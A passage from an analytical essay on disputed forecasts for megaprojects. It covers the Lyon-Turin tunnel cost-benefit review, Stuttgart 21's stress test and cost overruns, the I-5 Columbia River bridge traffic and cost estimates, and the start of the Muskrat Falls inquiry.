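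Manski proposes starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the wide range of results they allow, and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows that range. Consultants told him that clients need a single figure. Ranges are also hard to publish during a fight over a megaproject, because if a promoter admits that a railway's net benefit could be anywhere from minus €2 billion to plus €3 billion, opponents will campaign on the minus €2 billion.

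Most people hear about a forecast as part of a story about the project. In *Battle of narratives*, Ninan and Sergeeva (2022) studied such stories in 113 news articles from 2009 to 2012 about HS2, a high-speed railway planned from London to Birmingham and further north. They found that promoters responded to opponents' counter-narratives by rejecting them, delaying an answer or accepting part of them.

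Supporters of the line answered some objections better than others. When a businessman said that the business case was unsound, they replied that the Victorian railway pioneers had seen no great early returns either, which did not address his point. When opponents said the line would harm the village of Great Missenden, a promoter gave a more relevant reply, that a main road, a railway and a row of pylons already stood between the village and the route. Asked about an estimated 50,000 bodies in a burial ground on the route, a spokesman said it was "really too early" to say. The government did accept part of the case against crossing the Chiltern hills and added 7.5 miles of tunnelling. Such concessions usually cost money, so they can also make the official cost forecast less accurate.

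Ninan and Sergeeva studied how the stories developed and did not check whether they were true. They therefore put sound and evasive rebuttals in the same categories, and a decision maker has to check the numbers to tell them apart.

### The Lyon-Turin tunnel

France and Italy are building a 57.5-kilometre rail tunnel under the Alps as part of a new line between Lyon and Turin. Campaigners in the Susa valley, known as No TAV after the Italian initials for high-speed trains, have opposed it since the 1990s. The official forecasts have a poor record. A Franco-Italian commission predicted in 2000 that 51.2 million tonnes of freight would cross this part of the border by road and rail in 2015, but only 22.1 million did. A second official forecast, in 2011, was for 58.4 million tonnes in 2035 and 97.3 million in 2053.

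These figures come from the Italian government's own reassessment, *Analisi costi-benefici del nuovo collegamento ferroviario Torino* (Ponti, Beria and colleagues, 2019). They also show how much the official case changed between 2000 and 2011. In 2000 the commission expected the line to move almost no freight from road to rail, and found a net loss of €542 million unless the line also carried lorries on trains. The 2011 analysis expected the line to raise rail's share of freight in 2035 from 26% to 55%, and found a net benefit of €12.1 billion using Italy's values and €15.0 billion using France's.

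By 2018 traffic was so far below forecast that Paolo Foietta, the government's commissioner for the line, argued that the project was justified whether or not traffic grew, because Europe had set targets for moving freight to rail. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect this kind of change, in which the commissioner no longer relied on the growth forecast but still supported the tunnel. Ponti and colleagues objected that, by his reasoning, Italy would have to build the line at any cost, even if road freight fell by almost two thirds.

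The reassessment came from the other coalition. The Five Star Movement, which had opposed the line, entered government in 2018, and its transport minister, Danilo Toninelli, asked the transport economist Marco Ponti to assemble a group of experts. An opposition politician complained that five of the six had openly opposed the project. In SIPoTra's *La volta che si è detto di no* (2026), Ponti and two other members accept that they had often criticised it, but reply that they did so as independent scholars and that the ministry published all their calculations. They also say they repeatedly asked for international supervisors, without success. Publishing the calculations let others find mistakes, but supervisors might have questioned the group's choices before politicians used the result against their opponents.

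The official side also recruited experts. The Osservatorio, the government body that promotes and studies the line, prepared its own submission to the review. According to its published minutes (Osservatorio Torino-Lione, 2018), it had help from Andrea Boitani, who had co-written the transport ministry's appraisal guidelines, and the economist Roberto Zucchetti. After the group reported, Cini, Siciliano and Zucchetti (2019) criticized the group's method.

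Ponti's group reported in February 2019 that finishing the line would leave Europe €7.0 billion worse off under the traffic levels the group considered realistic, and €7.8 billion worse off under traffic levels based on the official forecasts. Both figures exclude €1.4 billion already spent. Velvet News (2019), citing the newspaper La Stampa, contrasted the group's estimate of just over €800 million in benefits with the €20 billion claimed by TELT, the company building the tunnel. The article did not mention that the group had subtracted €4.5 billion in lost fuel tax and motorway tolls to reach the smaller figure.

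The sixth expert, Pierluigi Coppola, did not sign the report. He had written a dissent eighteen days earlier, *Nota sulla Analisi costi-benefici del nuovo collegamento ferroviario Torino* (Coppola, 2019), in which he objected most strongly to counting the lost fuel tax. He also argued that the tunnel would last at least 100 years, not 60, that the 3% discount rate was too high, and that without the tunnel Italy would have to spend €1.4–1.7 billion on making the old line safe. The group did test this last point by subtracting up to €1.5 billion for safety work and €347 million for restoring the construction sites, which improved its result to minus €5.7 billion.

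### Whether lost tax is a cost

Critics said that a tax should not count as a cost because it only transfers money from one party to another. The Ordine degli Ingegneri (2019), a professional body for engineers, said the same of tolls. The principle is correct, but it does not justify deleting the lost tax from the group's calculation.

Suppose a shipper pays €1,300 to send a load by lorry, of which €1,000 covers the driver, vehicle and fuel and €300 is fuel tax and tolls. Sending it by rail costs €1,340, counting the extra handling and delay. The tunnel cuts this to €1,280, so the shipper switches and gains €20. The lorry had also caused €170 of pollution, accidents and road wear. The change for society as a whole is:

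Shipper's gain + harm avoided − tax and tolls lost = 20 + 170 − 300 = −€110

Counting resources directly gives the same answer. The lorry trip used €1,000 of resources and did €170 of harm, while the rail trip uses €1,280 of resources. These figures exclude tax. But the shipper's €20 gain is based on prices that include tax, so it already contains the €300 that the shipper no longer pays. If an analyst counts the €20 but leaves out the loss to the government and the motorway company, the switch appears to bring a benefit of €190.

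Ponti's group measured benefits from what shippers pay, so it was right to subtract the lost tax and tolls. Coppola was right that the European Commission's guide tells analysts to use prices without tax, but they then have to remove tax from both sides of the comparison. In *Commento all'Analisi costi-benefici del nuovo collegamento ferroviario Torino*, Cottarelli and Galli removed only the lost revenue. They asked why the money taxpayers saved did not offset the lower tax receipts, but Ponti's group had already counted that saving as part of the shippers' gain.

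Their recalculation is still useful because it shows how much depended on this one issue. They also calculated a result for Italy alone, counting the avoided legal costs of cancellation as a benefit of the project. Government lawyers estimated those costs at up to €1.7 billion.

| Calculation | Group's "realistic" traffic | Official 2011 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ponti's group | −€7.0bn | −€7.8bn |
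| Without lost tax and tolls | −€2.5bn | +€6.3bn |
| Italy only, without lost tax and tolls, and with cancellation costs avoided | +€0.1bn | +€5.8bn |

The group's conclusion depends on its estimate that lorries paid about 80% more in tax and tolls than the cost of the harm they did. If the harm cost more than the tax and tolls, moving freight to rail would benefit society. For the whole project to break even, the environmental and safety benefits would have to be worth 2.2 times the group's estimate under the official traffic forecast, or 4.9 times under the group's own forecast. A much higher value for carbon emissions might be enough under the official forecast, but probably not under the group's. The group also assumed that diesel lorries would go on paying today's fuel taxes until 2059. If electric lorries replace them, moving freight to rail will lose much less tax, but it will also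 prevent much less pollution.

Nearly two thirds of the lost revenue on the group's own traffic would have gone to motorway companies. Cottarelli and Galli reasonably wondered whether the government realised how heavily the verdict depended on these companies' profits. A government may give those profits less weight than other people's gains, but that would be a value judgement rather than a correction to the calculation.

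Coppola, like Cottarelli and Galli, also found it paradoxical that the result worsened as the tunnel attracted more freight. This is what should happen if each switch to the tunnel costs society money. But the paradox does point to a weakness that the group acknowledged in the €7.8 billion figure. The tunnel would cut the cost of rail freight by about €7 a tonne on journeys averaging some 1,300 kilometres, which could hardly attract as much freight as the official forecast assumed. If it did, shippers must have been gaining far more than the group allowed for.

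The argument about tax drew attention away from a larger difference, in the estimated benefits to freight. Before Ponti's group reported, lavoce.info's *Perché facciamo così l'analisi costi-benefici* (2019) pointed out that the official 2011 analysis had also subtracted more than €16 billion in lost tax and tolls. That analysis still found a large net benefit because it credited shippers and logistics firms with €29.7 billion. Ponti's group, using the official traffic figures, credited freight users with €2.3 billion. The two studies covered different works and periods, so these amounts are only roughly comparable, but the gap between them is larger than the difference between the studies' overall results.

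The 2011 analysis had compared the full cost of running lorries with the cost of running trains, but the tunnel would make trains only about €7 a tonne cheaper. Any saving beyond that was already available, and shippers had turned it down, presumably because lorries were more convenient or reliable. The best counterargument is that many shippers had no real choice because the old line is too steep for long, heavy trains. To allow for this, the group tested a saving of €10.50 a tonne, but its result improved by only €0.5 billion, so the group had the better argument on this point.

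With the lost revenue left out, the project still shows a net loss for Europe as a whole under the group's traffic forecast, but a net gain under the official one. Critics who reject the group's accounting would also need traffic well above the group's forecast to show a gain. The group had no traffic model and based its lower scenario on rough assumptions. Traffic has since been even lower. SIPoTra puts 2024 traffic at 21.9 million tonnes, less than in 2017 and barely more than forty years earlier. A landslide had closed the existing railway that year, but the line carried only 2.7 million tonnes in 2017, when it was open.

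By July 2026, according to SIPoTra, the estimated cost had also grown by 23% in real terms, from €9.6 billion to €11.8 billion. The group had left overruns out of its main calculation but found that a 20% overrun would increase the loss to €8.3 billion. Both changes weaken the economic case, but neither has stopped the project. Giuseppe Conte's government, which had commissioned the analysis, let the line go ahead in 2019, and Conte argued that cancelling it would cost Italy more than finishing it.

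### Stuttgart 21

The experts in Stuttgart argued face to face on live television, whereas those in Italy argued mostly through reports and newspapers. Stuttgart 21 replaces the city's terminus, which has 16 platform tracks, with an underground station that has eight. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, said that the new station would handle more trains because they can run straight through it instead of reversing out. Opponents said that eight tracks would become a bottleneck and proposed modernising the terminus.

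They also disagreed about cost. A 2009 funding agreement priced the project at about €3.1 billion and provided for risks up to about €4.5 billion. Germany's federal audit office had already warned of at least €5.3 billion. Vieregg-Rössler, a consultancy working for the Green Party and an environmental group, had estimated €6.9–8.7 billion in 2008.

On 30 September 2010 police turned water cannon on demonstrators in the park beside the station and injured more than a hundred people. The state government then agreed to arbitration under Heiner Geißler, a former general secretary of the governing Christian Democrats whom many opponents also trusted. From 22 October the two sides spent eight days debating on camera. Geißler made the experts explain their jargon, and Deutsche Bahn had to defend its timetable and costs against people who knew railways well. Accountants who examined its cost estimate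 found it optimistic but did not reject the €4.5 billion ceiling.

Geißler recommended, in a non-binding verdict, that construction continue with improvements, because Deutsche Bahn already had planning permission, cancelling would be expensive, and the opponents' alternative had neither permission nor funding. This was an example of lock-in, since the railway's head start counted in its favour regardless of which station was better. Geißler made his recommendation conditional on a computer simulation, known as the stress test, showing that the new station could handle 30% more trains in the busiest hour than the terminus did, with good operating quality.

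Deutsche Bahn ran the simulation, and the Swiss consultancy SMA checked it. In July 2011 SMA confirmed that the new station could take 49 trains between seven and eight in the morning, compared with 37 at the time. Opponents objected that the result had earned only the second-best grade under the railway's own rules, a grade that allows trains to leave the station as late as they arrived. They had taken "good" to mean the top grade. The test also compared the new station with the terminus's existing timetable, not with what a modernised terminus could handle, so it could not show which plan offered more capacity. Geißler proposed a compromise with a smaller terminus above ground and four tracks below, but no one with the power to adopt it did so.

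By then the Greens, who opposed the project, led the state government. They put the state's share of the funding to a referendum in November 2011, and 58.9% voted against withdrawing it. Again, an outside event settled what the evidence could not. Winfried Kretschmann, the Green premier, was still not persuaded that the station was a good idea, but he accepted the result because he could hardly cancel the project after losing the vote.

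When the voters decided, the project was supposed to cost no more than €4.5 billion. A year later Deutsche Bahn raised its estimate by €1.1 billion and warned of further increases. Its board approved up to €6.5 billion in 2013 and €8.2 billion in 2018, and by the end of 2023 the estimate was about €11 billion plus a reserve of €500 million. These totals include years of inflation, so the real overrun is smaller than it looks, but Vieregg-Rössler's estimate was still far closer than Deutsche Bahn's. The station was once due to open in 2019. In November 2025 Deutsche Bahn abandoned its latest plan, a partial opening in December 2026, without naming a new date.

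The televised sessions calmed the conflict and led to some design improvements. They also replaced a vague quarrel about capacity with a test that the station could pass or fail, although the two sides still disagreed about what counted as a pass. The sessions settled very little about cost, on which the opponents were right. The accountants worked from the railway's figures and had only a few weeks. The television setting may also have made agreement harder. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected experts to learn from one another in a professional forum, but conceding a point is harder in front of a television audience that includes one's own supporters.

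### Unequal resources

In both disputes the promoter had most of the data, staff and models. Italy's transport ministry had no working traffic model to give Ponti's group, and eighteen transport specialists then criticised the group for not using one. The group accepts this criticism but says it could not have built a model in the few months it had. A promoter can also withhold its analysis. According to Trasporti-Italia's *Tav Torino-Lione*, the public could not consult the 401-page official analysis until the Province of Turin and the No TAV movement put it online. Even then, Ponti's group could not reproduce the results, because the document left out the table of transport costs they were based on.

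Critics without a model often have to borrow the promoter's numbers and change the ones they distrust. Ponti's group did this with the official traffic forecast. In the United States, the economist Joe Cortright has built his case against the Columbia River bridge largely from the highway agencies' documents. This approach costs little, and promoters find it hard to dismiss their own data, but any errors the critics miss end up in both forecasts. A public body can instead pay for a separate forecast, as Seattle did when it commissioned an independent study of electricity demand in the 1970s. The two sides can also agree on data and methods before anyone calculates a result, a practice called joint fact-finding. In Stuttgart, the two sides did not agree beforehand on what "good" operating quality meant, and they were still arguing about it after the simulation was finished.

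## How an agency controls access to its estimates

A promoter that holds most of the data also decides when others see it. It can withhold a draft, call an estimate unfinished, choose which traffic model goes into the public documents, or answer a records request narrowly. All of these have come up in two attempts to replace the Interstate 5 (I-5) bridge over the Columbia River between Portland, Oregon, and Vancouver, Washington.

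The older of the bridge's two spans opened in 1917. The bridge has three narrow lanes in each direction, lifts to let ships through, and might not survive a major earthquake. The only other road crossing in the area is the I-205 bridge, 6.5 miles to the east. The two states' highway agencies first planned a wider, tolled bridge with light rail and rebuilt interchanges, called the Columbia River Crossing. After that project collapsed, they revived most of it as the Interstate Bridge Replacement Program.

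### Two traffic forecasts for one bridge

The case for the Columbia River Crossing relied partly on growing traffic. The project's 2011 environmental statement, in the chapter *Existing Conditions and Environmental Consequences*, put traffic on the old bridge at 134,000 trips on an average weekday in 2005. Its forecast for 2030 was 178,000, according to Joe Cortright, a Portland economist and long-time opponent of the project, quoted in Vancouver Business Journal's *Study: I-5 tolls would produce gridlock on I-205*. *CRC Financial Analysis*, an earlier report by his consulting firm, Impresa, gives the official 2030 figure as 184,000. It also notes that traffic fell by about 7,000 vehicles a day in the first few years after 2005, although the forecast was for a rise of about the same size.

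The project also needed an investment-grade forecast to borrow against the tolls, and it hired the consultancy CDM Smith to make one. Cortright obtained some of the firm's early results through a public records request and published them in September 2013. BikePortland's *Traffic projections ‘invalidate the transportation rationale for the CRC’* (2013) reported that, according to these results, a toll on the old bridge would cut I-5 traffic from 124,000 vehicles a day to 78,400 in 2016, while traffic on the free I-205 bridge would rise from 140,000 to more than 188,000.

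According to *Columbia River Crossing Updated Net Toll Revenue Projections* (Baker, Kaehler and colleagues, 2013), CDM Smith then changed several inputs, including the toll rates and the value of drivers' time. CDM Smith's final report, *Columbia River Crossing Investment Grade Traffic and Revenue Study*, came out in December 2013 with a slightly higher figure of 83,800 for 2016. The table compares the report's forecasts with those in the environmental statement.

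| Vehicles a day on the I-5 bridge | 2016 | 2022 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental statement, tolled, weekdays | – | – | 178,000 | – |
| CDM Smith, tolled, weekdays | 89,400 | 93,700 | – | 120,400 |
| CDM Smith, tolled, all days | 83,800 | 85,300 | – | 109,000 |
| CDM Smith, new bridge without a toll, all days | – | 162,000 | – | 177,800 |
| CDM Smith, old bridge without a toll, all days | – | 134,800 | – | 138,200 |

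In *Testimony on HB 4113 Financial Risks of the Columbia River Crossing*, a set of slides for Oregon legislators, Cortright (2014) claimed that the bridge would get only half the traffic forecast in the environmental statement. This overstates the gap, because the environmental statement counted weekday traffic, which is heavier. If CDM Smith's weekday traffic grew steadily between 2022 and 2036, it would reach about 108,000 vehicles in 2030, or 61% of the official forecast. The gap would still be very large, and even in 2036 the new bridge would carry fewer vehicles than the old one did in 2005.

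### Why the forecasts differed

Matt Garrett, the director of Oregon's transport department, answered in a letter that the lenders' study was "fundamentally different" from the environmental analysis and had "very different goals in mind" (quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Oregon DOT justifies a highway boondoggle with its pants on fire*, 2013). He was right that the goals differed. Engineers use an environmental statement's traffic figures to decide how wide a bridge should be, so they would rather overestimate traffic than underestimate it, whereas lenders prefer a cautious forecast.

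Both forecasts assumed a toll on the new bridge, but at different rates. According to Cortright, CDM Smith's lowest rate, $2.60, was about as high as the environmental statement's peak rate.

The modellers also disagreed about how drivers would react. The environmental statement valued a driver's hour at $14.68 in 1994 dollars (about $23 in 2013 dollars), up from $9.88 in the draft. CDM Smith surveyed bridge users and arrived at $12.68 in peak periods and $10.95 at other times. Leaving fuel aside, a driver who values an hour at $23 will accept a detour of up to six and a half minutes to avoid a $2.50 toll. A driver who values it at $12.68 will accept almost twelve minutes, which makes I-205 attractive to many more people. The two models may have applied these values to different trips, but a gap of that size would matter in any toll forecast.

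CDM Smith estimated that in 2036 a new bridge would carry 177,800 vehicles a day without a toll and 68,800 fewer with one. About 37,800 of those would cross on I-205 instead. The other 31,000 would not cross the river at all, because people would take the train or bus, combine trips, find a destination on their own side or stay at home.

Tolls and goals do not explain the whole difference. A January 2014 front page of *The Oregonian*, reproduced in Cortright's slides, compared forecasts for the two existing bridges with no new construction or tolls. The 2011 study expected their combined traffic to grow by 40%, while CDM Smith expected 10%. CDM Smith accounted for two things already known by 2011: its population and job forecasts reflected the 2008–09 recession, and it assumed that the I-5 bridge had little room left for more cars in most peak periods.

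Officials told the newspaper that the new figures were conservative and that even the lower traffic would raise at least $1.35 billion. But according to Cortright's slides, Garrett had told legislators that CDM Smith's estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. If so, the estimates were a central forecast, and a lender's caution cannot explain why the environmental statement's figure was so much higher.

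The lower traffic forecast weakened the argument for a much wider crossing, but it did not change the earthquake risk to the old bridge, and reducing traffic is one purpose of a toll. The forecast also contradicted the environmental statement's conclusion that the project would hardly affect I-205, which CDM Smith expected to carry 28% more traffic in 2036 than it would without the project. Officials called this increase a necessary consequence of relieving I-5.

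The order in which the forecasts appeared favoured the project. The environmental process, with its higher forecast, ended in 2011. Oregon published the lenders' study in January 2014, days before a legislative oversight meeting and a last, unsuccessful attempt to fund the project.

### Which model goes into the environmental statement

The successor programme published its own draft environmental statement in September 2024. BikePortland's *Oregonians struggle to comment on Interstate Bridge project due to ‘make believe’* (2024) reported that some critics said they could not comment on it properly because its traffic data were wrong. It also reported allegations that officials had "cooked the books" to justify a wider freeway. Cortright argued in City Observatory's *IBR’s DSEIS uses the least accurate forecast* that the two states had paid for three forecasts and used the worst one.

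The draft relied on the regional traffic model kept by Metro, the Portland area's planning agency. The programme had also paid the consultancy Stantec $787,000 for a toll study, finished in 2023. The third forecast was CDM Smith's from 2013, which had cost $1.5 million. City Observatory compared how closely each model reproduced actual traffic counts:

| Model | Year of counts | Where and when compared | Typical error |
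|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 2015 | 32 lines across the region, weekday totals | 14.5% |
| Stantec | 2015 | The same 32 lines, weekday totals | 2.5% |
| CDM Smith | 2010 | 11 places, by the hour | 2.5% |
| CDM Smith | 2010 | The I-5 and I-205 bridges, by the hour | 0.8% |

The error is a root mean square. The analyst squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few large misses count heavily.

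These percentages measure how well a model fits the past. Modellers adjust a toll model until it matches the counts, so a low error partly reflects that adjustment and does not guarantee a good forecast for decades ahead. CDM Smith's results come from different places and a different year, so only the Metro and Stantec figures are directly comparable. Leaving out CDM Smith's study is easy to defend, since it was eleven years old and assumed tolls would start in 2015.

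Leaving out Stantec's study is harder to justify. The programme had commissioned it, and it was newer than Metro's model. It also corrected an error in that model, which had overestimated traffic on the road in question, the I-5 bridge, by 18%. Stantec's model came within 1%.

The best defence of the programme's choice is that Stantec's own report called the calibration of Metro's model "adequate for planning purposes". A regional model also covers homes, jobs and public transport across the whole area, and planners who use it for every project can compare the results. Stantec itself started from Metro's trip tables and road network, so its study was more a correction than a rival forecast. But the programme could therefore have adopted the correction, or at least explained why it had not.

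Overestimating traffic on the old bridge can make a new one look less harmful. In CDM Smith's figures for 2036, a new bridge without a toll would attract 39,600 more vehicles a day than the old one. If a modeller overestimated traffic on the old bridge by 18% but got the new bridge right, the estimated increase would shrink to about 14,700, and the estimated extra noise and exhaust would shrink too. A faulty model would probably inflate both traffic figures, though perhaps not equally, because the old bridge is already full at busy times and the new one would not be.

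Stantec's forecast, one of the other two, was on the programme's website, so City Observatory went too far in calling both "suppressed". But according to City Observatory, the draft statement's 1,121-page transport report did not mention Stantec's forecast, so members of the public had to know that it existed before they could ask why the numbers differed.

Cortright also argued that the omission broke federal law. He cited a 2007 ruling that highway officials should not have used old population forecasts when their own experts had newer ones readily available. The ruling helps his argument about Stantec's study, but it concerned outdated data rather than a choice between models built for different purposes. The programme published its final environmental statement in April 2026. In slides for Washington's transportation commission, the programme's interim administrator, Francis (2026), said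 the additions included replies to comments on the draft and newer data on population and bridge lifts.

### The estimate of August 2025

The programme was slower to release its cost estimates than its traffic forecasts. In December 2022 it told legislators that the bridge and five miles of rebuilt freeway would probably cost $6 billion, within a range of $5 billion to $7.5 billion. It announced on its website that it had "recently completed" a Cost Estimate Validation Process, in which experts from inside and outside the programme review its costs and risks.

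City Observatory asked Washington's highway agency for the documents. The agency replied in January 2023 that "no records exist" and that none would be available before March (Cortright, 2023, *CEVP*). Cortright saw no evidence that anyone had done the analysis. It is more likely that the experts had met but nobody had finished the report, since the administrator at the time had told legislators that a report was still to come. But he had also told them that it would list well over a hundred risks, and it is hard to see how his staff could have identified that many without writing them down.

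In January 2024 the programme said it would produce new figures. It still had none to offer on 15 December 2025, when its staff appeared before a committee of 16 legislators from the two states. Francis apologised. John Ley, a Washington representative, said he was "extremely disappointed", and Thuy Tran of Oregon asked for a date. Cortright testified that he thought the staff were hiding a much higher cost.

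The staff did have new figures. A 15 August document headed "IBR Program–Fixed Span Cost Estimate" put the cost at $13.6 billion. Cortright obtained it through a records request and gave it to the Oregon Journalism Project, a nonprofit newsroom. Willamette Week published the newsroom's story, *Interstate Bridge Staff Hid Information About Ballooning Cost of Giant Highway Project*. The reporters showed the figures to Ley and Tran on 7 January 2026, and Tran said the staff had "lied, on the record".

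Francis denied hiding anything. She replied that the document was a draft, validation takes several rounds, and her staff were still working through the risks and their costs. "We do not yet have a new cost estimate," she wrote. The office of Oregon governor Tina Kotek added that the programme had told the public costs were likely to rise.

Ley suspected that staff had withheld the estimate for political reasons. In September 2025 the Oregon legislature had met in a special session to raise fuel taxes and vehicle fees for the state's highway department, and he thought that news of a $13.6 billion bridge would have killed the bill. The dates fit his theory, but he offered no other evidence, and staff who simply disliked giving out unfinished figures would also have withheld the estimate.

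The official estimate came out on 17 March 2026. Neumann (2026), in *Interstate Bridge cost soars 140%, adding billions to project estimate*, reported a range of $13.5 billion to $15.2 billion and a likely cost of $14.4 billion. The August draft was within that range, less than 6% below the likely cost.

Francis's slides list the reasons for the increase. Highway construction prices had risen by about 58% nationally since the 2022 estimate. Applying that rise to the whole $6 billion gives about $9.5 billion, which overstates the effect because the 2022 figure already allowed for some inflation. At least $4.9 billion of the increase therefore came from other causes. The programme had moved the completion date from 2034 to 2045, which added years of staff costs and future inflation. It had also switched from a P60 to a P70 estimate to meet federal requirements.

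One item on the list casts doubt on the old estimate more than it explains the new one. In 2022 the programme took most of its quantities, such as amounts of material, from the abandoned Columbia River Crossing, and only later calculated them from its own designs.

### The case for keeping a draft back

Agencies have good reasons not to publish every draft. An early figure may contain mistakes, and people tend to remember the first number they hear. Engineers who expect their working papers to appear in a newspaper may write down less, or leave out the risks that look worst. Public records laws often let officials keep some preliminary advice private for this reason.

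An agency may also restrict access to its estimates to protect its negotiating position, since a contractor who knows what the owner expects to pay has little reason to ask for less. This matters a good deal for the Interstate Bridge Replacement Program on the Columbia River, where only one team of firms has bid. But the programme did not rely on this argument in January, and its *Cost Estimate Validation Process (CEVP) Report* (2026), published in March, has an appendix of results for individual work packages.

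The design was also unsettled in December 2025, because the Coast Guard did not approve a fixed bridge until January. A bridge that opens for ships would have cost up to $1.7 billion more, so an administrator could reasonably have hesitated to give a single total.

These are reasons not to give legislators a single, final-looking number, but they do not justify leaving legislators with an estimate that the staff had good reason to think was far too low. If the August draft was off by up to 20% in either direction, the cost would have been between $10.9 billion and $16.3 billion, entirely above the published range of $5 billion to $7.5 billion. The real cost would have had to be at least 45% below the draft to fall within the published range. Cortright made the same point when he said that the issue was "the range of expected costs" and not one final number.

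Francis could have told the committee that unvalidated work suggested a figure more than twice the old one, that the design was not yet final, and that a validated range would follow in the spring. She had little to lose by saying so, because the programme was already warning that the price would rise. Legislators knew it would rise but not by how much, which a committee needs to know when deciding how to pay for a bridge.

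Validation also turned out to be a poor guide to which figure deserved trust. The programme told the public that the 2022 estimate had been validated, but the likely cost it gave was less than half of the 2026 figure. The unvalidated draft was nearly right, though nobody could have known that in December, and an unchecked estimate could easily have been worse. But the programme called the validation process complete in 2022, when it had no report to show and wanted to reassure legislators. Three years later it treated a detailed estimate as if it did not exist because the same process was incomplete.

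Neither the traffic figures nor the cost figures in this case are a clear example of strategic misrepresentation, because the rival figures were made at different times. The staff may well have believed the $6 billion figure when they published it, but by December it was three years old and outdated, and they let it stand. The effect on a legislator who relies on it is much the same as that of misrepresentation, but the remedy is different, since a better forecast already existed and better forecasting would not have helped.

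### What a records request can and cannot do

In both rounds of the dispute, a records request produced figures before the agencies were ready to publish them. Cortright had CDM Smith's early results about three months before the final report, and the draft cost estimate about two months before the official one.

Requests are a late check on forecasts, though. When the legislators saw the draft cost estimate, it was almost five months old, and the special session and the December hearing were over. A request can only produce what somebody has written down, and the person making it usually has to guess that a document exists. In its reply of January 2023, the agency gave an answer that may have been true in a narrow sense but told the public nothing about what its experts had found.

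Obtaining estimates also takes someone with the time and skill to keep asking. Cortright has followed the bridge for about 20 years, and few projects have a critic like that. He opposes the project and chooses what to publicise and how to describe it. His claim of "half as much traffic" went beyond the figures he used. But City Observatory posted CDM Smith's report in full, so anyone can check his arithmetic against the source.

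### The bridge that the money covers

The programme has since published much more. Its March report and a July supplement, the Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *Cost Estimate Validation Process (CEVP) Update Report* (2026), both contain a register of risks. Equipment World's *Contractor Search Begins for $14.4B Washington-Oregon I-5 Bridge Replacement* divides the $14.4 billion into $7.8 billion for construction without complications, $4.2 billion for risk and $2.4 billion for inflation.

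The states cannot yet pay for all of it. In March they said they would begin with core works costing $7.65 billion, which include the bridge, its connections to I-5, light rail to Vancouver and the removal of the old bridge. They had $5.5 billion available and hoped for another $1 billion from the Federal Transit Administration.

By May the programme had defined a smaller first phase, which would cost $5.68 billion. Francis's slides listed $5.69 billion in available funding. The new phase leaves room for light rail on the bridge but pays only for its design. The programme had also merged several contracts into one, removed some risks from the estimate and raised the expected contribution from tolls from $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion. It had spent two months looking for ways to close the gap, and the resulting cost was within $10 million of the budget. Each of these changes may be sound, but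 there is almost nothing to spare if any of them proves optimistic. In June the two states certified the Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *2026 Initial Financial Plan* (2026) to the federal government.

In late September the programme received its only bid, from a joint venture led by the contractor Kiewit. OPB's *Interstate Bridge project likely to be designed by firm with history of* (2026) notes that Kiewit is also working on Oregon's Abernethy Bridge, whose expected cost has risen from $250 million in 2018 to about $800 million now. Seattle DJC's *Interstate bridge megaproject RFP is out* (2026) reports that the programme sent the joint venture its formal request for a proposal in late November. The two sides are due to negotiate the design and the price in 2027, so no builder has yet agreed to the $5.68 billion estimate.

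Tolls are supposed to start in 2028 and supply more than a quarter of the money for the first phase. Investors will want an investment-grade forecast before they buy bonds backed by those tolls, as they did in 2013. The environmental statement has been final since April 2026, so an investment-grade forecast that arrives after that date can still change how much the states can borrow but can hardly change the size of the bridge.

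## What boards and ministers were told: Muskrat Falls and HS2

Joe Cortright's records requests on the Columbia River produced a few documents he had guessed might exist. A public inquiry can go much further, because it can demand emails, drafts and minutes and question the people who wrote them. The inquiry into Muskrat Falls, a hydroelectric dam in Labrador, in eastern Canada, held 140 days of hearings and heard 134 witnesses, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Less formal reviews have examined HS2, the British high-speed railway. In both cases, outsiders can now follow an estimate from the engineers who made it to the directors and ministers who relied on it.

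### Two plans for Newfoundland's electricity

Muskrat Falls is an 824-megawatt power station with transmission lines that carry its electricity to the island of Newfoundland. Nalcor, the provincial government's energy company, planned and built it. The government approved the project in December 2012 at C$6.2 billion plus C$1.2 billion in financing costs. By March 2020 the estimate was C$10.1 billion plus C$2.6 billion in financing costs, according to the inquiry judge's report, *Muskrat Falls* (LeBlanc, 2020). The total later passed C$13 billion.

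News reports often said that the cost of Muskrat Falls had doubled, from $6.2 billion to $12.7 billion. Edmund Martin, who ran Nalcor until 2016, correctly objected in *Statement of Edmund Martin* (2020) that only the second figure included interest. Measured consistently, the cost had risen by 63% without financing and 72% with it.

A utilities regulator would normally decide which source of power was cheapest for consumers, but in 2000 the government had exempted dams on the lower Churchill River from regulation. Nalcor therefore made the case for its own project. It compared a plan that included the dam with one that relied on oil-fired generation, small dams and some wind power on the island. For each plan it added up the construction, fuel and operating costs until 2067 and discounted them to a present value, which was much lower for the plan with the dam.

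The dam's costs come early and its fuel savings come late, so the plans with and without it are exposed to different errors. At a discount rate of 7%, an extra $1 billion of construction cost in the third year adds $816 million to a plan's present-value cost, while the same increase in fuel costs in the thirtieth year adds only $131 million. Nalcor tested how the result changed with fuel prices, demand and construction costs. But it never ran a combination in which the plan without the dam was cheaper, although LeBlanc thought many such combinations were possible. It also treated its fuel price forecasts for 2032 and 2067 as equally certain.

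LeBlanc was more troubled by the alternatives that Nalcor had ruled out. The province could have waited until 2041, when a long contract for power from the much larger Churchill Falls station expires. Nalcor had calculated early on that waiting would cost more than the dam but less than the plan it chose to compare with the dam, so leaving this option out made the dam's cost advantage look bigger. Nalcor also capped wind at 10% of the island's energy for the whole period, even though the literature review it relied on expected higher shares to become possible soon. It dismissed offshore natural gas based on private conversations with oil companies, which outsiders could not check.

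He criticized Nalcor for not doing enough work to know whether any of these alternatives would have been cheaper, because it was already committed to the dam. He did not find that any of them would have been. Someone who firmly believed in the project could have made the same analytical mistakes honestly.

### A narrow question for the regulator

By the spring of 2011, public concern about the dam was growing. Officials proposed that an independent consultant review the whole scheme, and the ministers for finance and natural resources agreed. Premier Kathy Dunderdale rejected the proposal without taking it to cabinet. Her government instead asked the regulator, the Public Utilities Board, which of Nalcor's two plans would cost less. Nalcor had helped draft the question, which excluded any third plan, and the board had about six months to answer it.

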